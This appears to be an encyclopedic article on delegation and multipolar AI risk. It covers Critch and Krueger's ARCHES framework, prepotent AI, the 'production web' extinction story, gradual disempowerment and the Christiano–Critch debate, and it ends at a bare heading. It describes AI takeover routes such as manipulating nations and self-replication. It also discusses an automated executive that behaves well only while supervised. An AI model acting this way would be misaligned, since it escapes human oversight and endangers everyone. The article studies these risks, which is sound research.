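# Many interacting AI systems or one aligned system: delegation problems in a multipolar AI future

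## Delegation, alignment and what "multipolar" means

Delegation means giving another party a task, along with some authority to act and some responsibility for the result. People have long delegated to one another through firms, ministries and committees. They now also delegate to AI systems, which answer customers, write software and pass parts of their work to other AI systems. AI safety researchers study how such arrangements go wrong, and some study how these failures could kill everyone.

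People who take that last possibility seriously disagree about where most of the danger lies. Many hold that the central task is to make one powerful AI system do what the person or institution behind it wants. Others reply that many systems, working for people with different aims, could ruin the outcome even if each one follows its instructions. Much of the vocabulary for this reply comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of twenty-nine research directions by Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger of the Mila institute in Montreal. *ARCHES* uses "existential" risk to mean only the risk of human extinction. It is easier to agree on whether any humans are left than on which other futures would be just as bad.

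### From one assistant to many

Suppose Ruth owns a flat and asks an AI assistant to find her a tenant. Ruth is the *principal*, the person the assistant acts for. In Critch and Krueger's notation, this is *single/single delegation*, where the first word gives the number of human stakeholders and the second gives the number of AI systems.

Ruth then sets up another assistant to keep her accounts, which makes the arrangement *single/multi*. The letting assistant gives an applicant an extra month to pay the deposit. The accounts assistant finds the deposit missing and sends the applicant a stern reminder. Both assistants have done their jobs, but Ruth may lose the tenant. When several systems serve one person, somebody therefore has to decide how their work fits together, as well as instruct each of them well.

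Suppose Ruth owns the flat jointly with her brother Paul and they share a single assistant. This is *multi/single* delegation. Ruth wants a quiet tenant at a moderate rent, Paul wants as much money as possible, and until someone decides how to weigh their preferences, there is no fact about what "the owners" want. If the applicant, Amir, also has an assistant, and it bargains with Ruth and Paul's assistant, the case becomes *multi/multi*. The neighbours, who will live beside whoever moves in, have no assistant in the negotiation.

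Ruth's assistant may pass the job of checking references to a specialised agent, which in turn queries a credit-scoring agent. This is a *delegation chain*, in which a person instructs an agent that hands parts of the task to further agents. Ruth remains the principal throughout, though she never deals with the agents at the far end and may not know that they exist. The arrangement still counts as single/multi, but that category doesn't distinguish assistants working side by side from assistants working under one another. Critch and Krueger compare the second structure to a company whose chief executive can't follow thousands of employees and relies on summaries from a few managers.

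The notation needs rules for counting stakeholders and AI systems. An institution counts as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough that an AI system could treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when a real institution meets that condition. AI systems count as separate if they run on separate computing units, physical or virtual, with dense connections inside each unit and much sparser ones between them. By that standard, a hundred copies of one model that only exchange messages would be a hundred systems. One could describe the whole collection as a single agent, but that would leave out the hard part, which is dividing the work and balancing each unit's freedom against the group's performance.

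Critch and Krueger also doubt that delegation would remain single/single for long once it worked well for powerful AI, because others would want a share of the system or a copy of it.

### Comprehension, instruction and control

Whatever the numbers, delegation in this scheme rests on three human capabilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. Ruth should know whether the assistant can read a lease before she lets it sign one. *Instruction* is the ability to tell the system what to do, such as the lowest rent to accept and the date by which the flat must have a tenant. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of the situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Ruth has control if she can cut off the assistant's access to her email and bank account.

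Critch put the same scheme more simply in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Comprehension carries information from the delegate to the person delegating, and instruction carries it back. Control is for when that exchange has broken down and the person has to take the task back. Critch and Krueger keep control separate because its whole purpose is to override every other channel, though they partly accept that shutting a system down is also an instruction.

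They define all three as things that people can or cannot do. This lets them avoid arguing about whether an AI system is really an "agent" with its own point of view, and keeps responsibility with the people who delegate.

The definitions become less clear as more people and systems are involved. If Ruth and Paul share an assistant, may either of them shut it down, or must both agree? Critch and Krueger think the answer could differ from system to system. Critch raised a similar question about comprehension with the Future of Life Institute. He asked whether a group understands a system if each member does, or whether the members must also be able to hold a productive meeting about it. Amir's involvement adds a conflict of interest, since he has every reason to hide from Ruth how his assistant bargains, and she would want to know.

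### Where alignment fits

Critch and Krueger describe *alignment* as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of some other entity, such as a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. But most of the technical work has dealt with *single-agent alignment*, which means making one AI system do what one person, its principal, wants.

*Intent alignment* is a weaker requirement. Critch, who associates the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano, takes it to mean that the system is trying to help its user. If Ruth's assistant does its best for her but misreads a clause in the lease and costs her a month's rent, it is still intent-aligned, even though she didn't get what she wanted. Critch thinks this is one of the few versions of alignment that is satisfactorily defined. He suspects that most people who use the broader term "alignment" mean only that AI should be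 good for more or less everybody, and that they haven't noticed how much they disagree about what that involves.

Critch told the Future of Life Institute that alignment is "a sub problem of most delegation problems". Each time someone hands over a task, the delegate has to do roughly what the delegator wants, which is an alignment problem. But delegation also raises other problems. Two obedient assistants may get in each other's way, several people may claim a say over one system, and it may be nobody's job to prevent damage that multiple parties cause together. Critch compares single/single delegation, from one person to one AI system, to the clay used to build a house, which is useful to understand but doesn't replace a design for the house.

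*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a 2020 essay on the same interview, treats single/single delegation as essentially the alignment problem. Critch and Krueger come close to saying the same. But even with one person and one machine, delegation seems to include control, which alignment leaves out. Ruth's power to lock the assistant out of her bank account is most useful when the assistant is *not* aligned with her.

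The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, suggested that the relation might also run in the opposite direction, since a system that was really aligned with people would handle delegation problems as they wished. Critch agreed that someone could build a superintelligent machine, align it with its creator, and ask it how society should be arranged. He called this approach mathematically valid but did not expect it to happen, because political tensions would rise as powerful institutions got closer to having such a machine. If one aligned system could settle everything else, solving alignment would solve delegation too. Critch's view of alignment as a sub-problem of delegation therefore rests partly on a forecast that no one will get the chance to try this undisturbed.

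His other doubt concerns "multi/multi alignment", a phrase that in his view "almost doesn't make sense". It could mean at least two things: that each system is aligned with its own stakeholder, or that the systems taken together are aligned with the stakeholders taken together. Ruth's and Amir's assistants can easily meet the first standard by bargaining hard for their clients. To meet the second, the two assistants together should produce the right rent, and Ruth and Amir disagree about what that is. Critch's own example is an economy full of AI systems in which some people quickly become poor while others quickly become rich, which is aligned for some of them but not for others. People also differ in what risks they would accept. Some would take a 1% chance of dying in return for twice the lifespan, and others would be horrified by the offer. Critch wants people to have these arguments,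 but separately from the question of whether AI causes human extinction, on which nearly everyone wants the same answer.

The phrase "aligned with the group" may still have a clear enough meaning once there is a rule for weighing people's wishes against each other. Critch and Krueger themselves mention weighting the preferences of different stakeholders as one way to run a shared system. But the word "alignment" doesn't specify the rule, and Ruth and Amir could disagree about that as sharply as they disagree about the rent.

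### What there are many of

AI researchers got the contrast between one centre of power and several from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished a *singleton* from a *multipolar* outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which effectively controls its domain and can permanently fend off internal and external threats to its supremacy. A dominant AI would qualify, but so would a world democracy or a body of global norms that included the means of enforcing them. Its essential feature is the ability to solve the major problems of global coordination. In a multipolar outcome there is no such agency, and several superintelligent powers compete.

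Bostrom counts centres of decision, and the number of machines hardly matters. A world government that runs a million AI systems is a singleton, but two hostile states with one system each are not. Later writers have used "multipolar" more loosely, so readers often need to check what each writer expects there to be many of.

"Multipolar" sometimes refers to many copies of one model. One firm trains the model and sells access to millions of customers, so millions of instances run at once. Because the instances are so similar, they may cooperate more easily than unrelated systems would, and they probably share the same faults. The firm can in principle retrain or withdraw all of them.

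With many developers, nobody has that option. Rival laboratories build systems of similar power, often because one shows what is possible and the rest reproduce it. Critch and Krueger see strong intellectual and economic incentives to do so. If one laboratory withdraws its model, customers can turn to another.

The number of principals is a separate matter from the number of AI systems. When Critch says that the future will be "massively multipolar", he mainly means that it will have many stakeholders. Their interests can clash even if they all use the same model from the same firm. They can even clash over a single system, as Ruth and Paul do.

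A national government can impose one rule on the self-driving cars of two rival companies, so that the cars have to cooperate. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he worries no central regulator could do the same for AI systems across the world. States would still be rivals even if each merged its laboratories into one.

Distinguishing these senses of "multipolar" matters because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. If every leading laboratory joined a single international project, there would no longer be many developers, but there would be as many principals as before, and they would now disagree within the project's governing board. The merger would greatly ease worries about races between laboratories, but it might not ease worries about conflict over whom the system serves.

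A workable definition of a multipolar scenario is a future in which no single AI system, developer or state has decisive control. In a unipolar scenario, one of them does. Under this definition, many copies of an AI system don't make a world multipolar if one firm can still switch them all off.

### General ability without a general machine

Bostrom's contrast assumes that very capable individual systems exist, and concerns how many there are. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, drops that assumption. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI, the ability to do any task that humans can routinely do) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and calls this the *patchwork AGI* hypothesis.

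Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the job and splits it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then assembles the results. The group can produce a financial analysis that no member could have produced alone. If such groups covered enough kinds of work, the network as a whole might be able to do nearly anything, and AGI would then be "a state of affairs" more than a thing that somebody built. The network could also include people, if the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow or physical tasks.

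Two arguments support the hypothesis. The first is that individual models are brilliant at some hard problems and poor at some easy ones, so they gain from pooling their skills. Tomašev and colleagues add that, when they wrote, most models could not manage software tasks that take a person three hours. This argument weakens as models improve, because the more one model can do by itself, the less need there is for a patchwork. The second argument, about cost, holds up better. The best model is an expensive way to do most tasks, so businesses will keep buying cheaper specialist models as long as they are good enough, and will need ways to route work among them. How dense the network gets then depends on how easy it is to add another agent, and common communication standards are already making that easier.

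If general ability did arise in this way, people might not notice. A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents may have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any of their members, across a wide enough range of subjects. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that divide into roles. In this model, better coordination, such as better task routing, better protocols or less noise in the channels between agents, is enough to carry a population across the threshold into collective ability. No agent has to change, so testing each one separately would not detect the shift. This result applies to real networks only if their coordination works in a similar way.

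A distributed system need not be multipolar, because "distributed" refers to where the ability is and "multipolar" to who has control. The world's general ability could be spread over a million small agents while one firm controlled them all by owning the agent that assigns their work.

### AI that people cannot stop

How capable would AI have to be before any of this threatened human survival? Bostrom's answer ran through *superintelligence*, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills included. Critch and Krueger think that this asks for more than is necessary, and put another concept in its place. An AI system or technology is *prepotent* if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, at present the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

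- *At least as impactful as humanity.* The resulting changes would be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- *Unstoppable to humanity.* No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the character of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

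The first condition roughly matches what the funder Open Philanthropy had called *transformative AI*, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people cannot stop. Critch illustrated the difference for the Future of Life Institute with an AI door-to-door salesman that covers the world's roofs with cheap solar panels. It would be transformative because it would upset energy markets and geopolitics, but it wouldn't be prepotent, because everybody could agree not to answer the door. Electricity is a harder case. Critch thinks humanity could probably give it up if everyone wanted to, though with great difficulty, and he takes it as a hint of how a technology might become unstoppable just by becoming part of everything people do.

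Critch and Krueger describe three capabilities that might each be enough for prepotence.

*Technological autonomy* is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industrialists in independent research and engineering. A system with this ability could build prepotent systems or expand its own industry in ways people cannot contend with, much as other animals cannot contend with ours.

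*Replication speed* is an AI system's ability to copy itself and use up the Earth's resources before civilisation can intervene. Similarly, a virus doesn't have to be cleverer than a large animal to kill it; it only has to get past the animal's immune system. Critch finds this route less plausible than technological autonomy.

*Social acumen* is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. In the interview, Critch imagines a system that wins public office through its speeches and then brokers deals between countries until no one can act against it. Whenever people begin to organise, it divides them again with a well-chosen threat or offer.

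That last picture doesn't quite fit the definition. We suppose under the definition that everybody suddenly agrees, and a system that survives only by keeping people from agreeing might well fall if they did. The version in which nations have already handed over their resources fits better, because agreement might then come too late to help.

None of the three requires ability in every domain. Many arguments about superintelligence assume that a dangerous system must behave like a rational agent pursuing goals, and Critch and Krueger also want to avoid that assumption. They describe prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, but still enough for a substantial risk of extinction. Prepotence does require less general intelligence, but neither property guarantees the other, since a human-level AI that its owners can switch off is not prepotent.

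*Unsurvivable AI* is AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. It is always prepotent, because if people could stop the process, they could survive it. Critch and Krueger also call it *misaligned prepotent AI*, so they too use "alignment" for humanity at large, with survival as the criterion. Critch later told the Future of Life Institute that he preferred "unsurvivable". Defining misalignment as extinction involves a value judgement, and oddly, a future worse than extinction could then count as aligned. He and Krueger kept the other name because some early readers liked it.

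The definitions don't imply the reverse. An unstoppable system could conceivably look after everyone's health and education forever. Whether anyone should try to build one is a separate dispute, and Critch is firmly against it.

A system can move from one category to the next while it is in use, and Critch and Krueger count the moment of change as a deployment. People may still be able to undo the effects of transformative AI, but they can at most steer the effects of prepotent AI, and once AI is unsurvivable they can no longer prevent their own extinction.

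All of these definitions apply to groups of machines as well as to single ones. Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. In one of their scenarios, a group of developers deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an open-source algorithm, which the system finds and uses to acquire the ability, making it prepotent. Neither group intended to create a prepotent system, and it is hard to say which of them created it. In another scenario, rival developers' systems fight a war that leaves the Earth uninhabitable. Together these systems count as unsurvivable AI, though each might have been survivable by itself.

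## The case that interaction among many systems is the larger danger

Critch told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that human extinction is most likely to result from *externalities*, which are costs of an action that fall on people other than the one who chose it. He had in mind AI systems with different designers and owners, each doing roughly what it should, whose combined effects nobody had planned for. This is a stronger claim than he and Krueger made in *ARCHES*. There they expressly declined to rank their research directions, and four of the five routes to unsurvivable AI that they listed involve a single team of developers. The full case that interaction is the larger danger is spread across *ARCHES*, the interview and Critch's later writing.

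### Why one system would become many

Suppose a firm has built the first AI system to which one person can delegate very large tasks with good results. Critch and Krueger describe four ways this single/single arrangement would end.

Outsiders, such as governments, would want to own the system or share control of it because it could do so much. The builders might also disagree about what to use it for. They may never have discussed this, since they weren't sure they would succeed in building it.

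The other two add machines. The firm could make money by selling copies, and rival research groups would want to build their own.

Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will probably have incentives to share control of it, to reproduce what it does, or both. They call this the *multiplicity thesis*. The thesis is only about incentives, which others might be unable to act on. A government could seize the system on the first day and forbid all copying, or a system could win decisive control within a week, before rivals had time to catch up.

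Even so, the thesis complicates any plan to solve the single/single problem first and deal with the rest later. The better a system obeys its owner, the more reason people have to copy it, so success with one person and one system would tend to bring on the harder problem of many people and many systems.

### A hundred obedient agents

Critch's usual example of an externality is pollution. Alice drives to work, arrives on time, and makes the air slightly worse for everyone, herself included. Her own share of the damage is tiny, so driving is worth it to her even if the total damage exceeds her gain. If she gives up her car while everyone else keeps theirs, she falls behind.

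AI agents could be in Alice's place. In a simple example, a hundred firms each have an agent that does exactly what the firm wants, which is to make money for it. Each agent can take an action that is worth 10 to its firm but does 20 of harm, spread evenly across all hundred firms, so each loses 0.2. The firm whose agent acts comes out 9.8 ahead.

It comes out 9.8 ahead whatever the other firms do:

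| Other firms whose agents act | Result for a firm that holds back | Result for a firm that acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +9.8 |
| 50 | −10 | −0.2 |
| 99 | −19.8 | −10 |

So every agent acts. Each firm gains 10 from its own agent's action but loses 0.2 a hundred times, or 20 in total, which leaves it 10 worse off than if no agent had acted.

No agent has malfunctioned here, and making the agents more obedient would not help. More capable agents could do more damage, since they would find more actions of this kind, and sooner. If one person owned all hundred firms, she would compare the gain of 10 with the harm of 20 and forbid the action. With separate owners, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by charging each firm more than 9.8 per action or by getting all the firms to sign a binding agreement. An agent would also hold back if it weighted other firms' losses about half as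 heavily as its own firm's, but then it would no longer be doing just what its owner wanted.

Real firms do sometimes reach such agreements, and the firms in this example would all have a motive to negotiate because the harm affects them all. Agreement is less likely when the harm falls mainly on people who have no agent negotiating for them, like the neighbours of Ruth's flat.

Harm can also build up without anybody profiting from it. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this kind of failure "is what is going to kill humanity", and gave the example of booking a neurologist during the COVID pandemic. One person makes the appointment, another tells the doctor about it, and a third is supposed to get the insurer's approval but may be off that day. The patient turns up and later receives a huge bill. Perhaps the patient should have rung the insurer, or the administrator or the doctor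 should have noticed, but no one in particular is at fault, and nobody involved wanted the patient to go without care.

He expects the public to hold the big AI companies to account for the kinds of safety that are obviously their job. He worries about a failure of coordination between three companies, or three industries, that nobody is responsible for preventing.

The clinic and the hundred firms need different remedies. Each firm knows what it is doing and gains by it, so a charge would work. Nobody at the clinic gains from the mistake, and the clinic lacks a person whose job is to check that all the other jobs fit together. Bureaucracies make such mistakes all the time and survive them because somebody gets the bill and complains, which makes the clinic a slightly comforting comparison. For such a failure to end in extinction, the damage would have to be enormous, and hard to undo by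 the time anyone complained.

### Why the damage might be fatal

Critch and Krueger expect damage on that scale because of the *Human Fragility Argument*. People need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, and air pressure, temperature and radiation within narrow limits. Machines can do without most of this, and already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. If AI became prepotent, meaning that it was changing the whole Earth and nobody could stop it, the planet could change in many ways, and many of these changes would remove something people need to live if they went on for long enough. Although any particular disaster is unlikely, the chance that at least one will happen is much higher.

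If there were twenty such necessities, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that all twenty would last would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. These numbers are invented, and real failures wouldn't be independent, because people who took good care of their water would probably take good care of their air as well.

Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent AI system to an arbitrary planet, which humans almost certainly couldn't live on. They accept that nobody will pick an AI system at random, and say that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. They don't claim to know how much effort would be enough, and the research they mention is mixed. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations",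 such as air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, find that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an incident.

The argument also assumes that AI is already unstoppable. It supports the claim that losing control would be fatal, but a separate argument is needed to show how people would lose control.

One possible explanation is *uncoordinated development*, Critch and Krueger's term for cases in which no single team was mainly responsible for building the unsurvivable AI. Their example is a system that becomes prepotent by picking up another group's open-source algorithm. Some people in both groups might foresee this, but the groups could still carry on because each gains by continuing with its own product, much as countries continue to emit carbon. The combined system was not planned, so no one has tried to make it safe.

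Critch and Krueger suggest that the world could accumulate "AI pollution" in this way. To prevent it, they want trusted assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do when combined.

A whole economy could become prepotent by the same route. Critch and Krueger imagine idealists setting up companies that run without people, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more transparent. Other such companies supply these with raw materials from mining, oil and forestry. If together the companies could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would have nothing to trade with them, and so no leverage over what they did.

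### The production web

Critch turned this idea into a story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software run their staff directly and even settle conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind those that do, so they start automating too.

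The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade materials, property, construction and utilities among themselves. New manufacturers appear, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity and somewhere to work. Together these companies form a *production web*, which can operate without input from outside companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers have received very generous retirement packages.

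At first people benefit greatly, because goods and services are extremely cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. It is nearly impossible to bring a legal case, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting more for less.

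Eventually everybody realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with long-term human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans die.

Critch then retells the story with changes. In one version, coding assistants replace the engineers first and the managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. Shutting down the web would now mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

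The fastest version takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency, and developers use it to build organisations that make deals without human managers. The organisations win people over with free food, cars and houses (100,000 houses a day by the end of the first year) while acquiring mines and factories. Eventually three of them divide the Earth between their self-copying factories, and humans die out in this version too.

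### A process that does not depend on who takes part

These versions all involve what Critch calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people may lead at different times. If you want to stop one person from going, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold that person back. Similarly, Critch thinks aligning or shutting down one company might not stop a production web, because other companies would take over its work.

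In the production web, competition keeps the process on course. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, whether automation began with the managers or the engineers. Critch doesn't want readers to think of the process as an agent with goals. He also doesn't think all such processes are bad, and would welcome, for example, a competitive market in AI regulation that kept pace with the technology.

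If a production web destroyed humanity, one could blame either the combined behaviour of many companies, none of them mainly responsible, or the competitive pressure that gradually excluded people. Critch regards these as compatible descriptions, like a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the human body. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He thinks both are arguably necessary.

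Critch sees a similar process in war. He imagines two hostile countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. In one version, machines retaliate automatically against any attack they detect. In another, human officers have orders to retaliate when the machines report an attack. A false alarm kills everybody in both versions, so having officers carry out the retaliation achieves very little. He grants that more reliable detectors would help, but each country would still be using threats to deter the other's threats.

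Critch wrote all the endings himself, so their agreement mostly shows what he finds plausible, not how robust these processes are. To show that an economy would return to the same path after a disturbance, someone would have to disturb a real or simulated one and see what happened. Critch also cites research on "races to the top", which suggests that competition doesn't always lower safety standards.

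One reader considered the post among the most important ever written on the subject but objected to its assumption that firms quickly adopt whatever is most efficient. The reader argued that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel, but thought more work on the scenarios could deal with most such problems. Another reader, whose opinion was similar to Paul Christiano's, thought the biggest problems concern agents and called the post a distraction from them.

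A detail in the story supports that objection. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which early training had tuned for productive business, and their own boards can't tell what these objectives are. This looks like a failure of single-agent alignment inside each company, in addition to anything that goes wrong between them. It is much less clear that competition would be as deadly among companies whose software did serve its owners.

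### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger, try to make this case without relying on opaque objectives. They argue that a society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system in it successfully pursues the goals people have given it.

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do now, a question that Critch's story leaves aside. Part of the answer, which they call *explicit* alignment, is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. But they think *implicit* alignment, which comes from institutions needing people, may be even more important. In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. You can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers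 and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because somebody needs your work.

Governments likewise need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can do all this work, institutions no longer need people in the same way. The explicit kind of alignment also weakens, because strikes have little force when employers can use AI instead, as do boycotts when the boycotters have no wages to spend.

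The nearest existing example is the *rentier state*, which relies on oil revenue or similar income and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can be less responsive to their people. But a rentier state still needs human police, soldiers and officials, so it is only a partial test of what would happen to a state that needed nobody.

Using one institution to correct another can give the correcting institution more power over people. Suppose AI takes most of the jobs, and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. The companies could also spend some of their growing wealth on influencing the government. Similarly, a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI-generated media gains more power over what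 they read and watch.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have less and less influence over anything important. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

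This fills a gap in Critch's production web scenario, which requires governments to fall behind the companies at some point. Critch says it doesn't matter how. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why governments might lose much of their motive to keep up. Their scenario also requires only that ordinary firms, officials and customers follow their incentives, not that companies form a closed circle and trade only with each other.

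In other respects, Kulveit and colleagues claim less than Critch. They count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, even if people live well, whereas *ARCHES* is only about extinction. They add that extinction could plausibly follow, but a reader might accept nearly all of their argument and still think extinction unlikely. They also describe whole societies as more or less "aligned", depending on how far those societies give people what they want, individually or collectively. Critch found a similar usage almost meaningless when many people want different things, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that theirs still needs clarifying.

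The importance of implicit alignment is also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows how much worse off people would be if it disappeared, or how far good laws could replace it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human power. That assumption needs a defence, since people losing power would have good reason to interrupt the progress while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resists will lose ground to those who don't. They suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. If only one country adopted them, it would give up income that its rivals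 kept.

### Crashes, wars and treaties

Since nobody has seen a production web, the historical evidence is indirect. Critch and Krueger's closest case is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to automated trading by competing parties. They also cite the First World War, in which military leaders had machine guns and mustard gas but hadn't adapted their tactics to them, and casualties were unprecedented.

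The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems with different owners can together produce a sudden failure that none of them planned. We can't estimate from it how often to expect such failures, because nobody writes about the days when the same kinds of systems traded without trouble. The markets also reopened the next morning, so anyone who argues from the crash to extinction has to assume that AI will act across far more of human life and that people won't be able to reverse what it does.

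The First World War is a weaker parallel, because the two sides meant to harm each other. It instead supports the point that leaders can take years to understand a new technology, and that millions of people can die because of the delay.

Critch and Krueger also give examples that support the optimists. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The problem was much like that of the hundred firms, and governments solved it in fourteen years. The engineers who set the internet's technical standards have also coordinated without a formal hierarchy.

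Fourteen years may not be fast enough for AI. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance greatly, but if polluting industries sped up the most, they could quickly wreck the environment. Some people might also use the upheaval to seize power. Everyone in this example is human, so the danger comes from speed and interaction rather than from machines with the wrong goals.

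Critch and Krueger think it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the solutions. They offer this value judgement "in place of a prediction" about whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. They consider pessimism most useful when it leads people to prevent what the pessimist predicted. One can agree that early work is wise without thinking that interaction is the larger danger, or even a probable one. It is enough that the danger is real and that solutions would take a long time to develop.

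In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch wrote that there is an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and become extinct as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. He offered this estimate as his own belief, and it can't be derived from the examples of the hundred firms or the flash crash.

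## The case that aligning each system comes first

Paul Christiano attributed the disaster in Critch's story of the production web to misalignment. He argued that it would not have happened if each company's AI had served its owners. Two other arguments also put single-agent alignment first, and a reader could accept any one of the three and reject the rest. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that an extra technical researcher probably does more good by working on intent alignment than on coordination. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that if alignment fails, several unaligned superintelligences would bargain with one another and leave people out, so having many of them would not protect people.

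### What would an aligned firm do with its money?

Christiano objected to Critch in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He accepted that competition would lead an aligned firm to automate completely, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. But he argued that competition doesn't explain what happens to the proceeds.

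Suppose Ruth owns shares in an automated steelworks. It has to buy ore, build furnaces and keep up with its rivals, but none of this gives it an obvious reason to stop paying Ruth or let her run out of water. In Critch's story, the machines still get electricity and new factories. Christiano thought that machines working for people would put the same effort into getting food and oxygen once those ran short. An aligned chief executive would have told the board where things were heading long before any shortage.

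Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, had made a similar objection. Critch asked her to point to a particular decision that showed misalignment, since a bad outcome doesn't prove that any one system was at fault. He also told Christiano not to treat alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero. Similarly, small flaws could ruin the result over many decisions, but only if nobody corrects them along the way.

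He then gave an example decision of his own. At first, a company's automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Even if the chief executive warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but they never strike a bargain, partly because of competition law. In this version, the companies' systems become less aligned because the companies fail to bargain.

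Christiano replied that a system that behaves well only while someone is checking is a textbook case of misalignment, and is what he would expect if alignment research made no progress. He said an aligned executive would keep serving the board without supervision. But he agreed that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining. Critch accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his story, though he would have said "imperfectly aligned".

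Critch's concession is more damaging than Christiano's. It means that the production web story doesn't show well-aligned systems collectively destroying humanity, while Christiano's concession leaves open that some other story could show this.

Another commenter wondered whether Critch and Christiano were imagining different meetings. If a few people can correct the executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description seems fair. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the executive was never aligned, and Christiano is right that the trouble started there.

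### The price of looking after people

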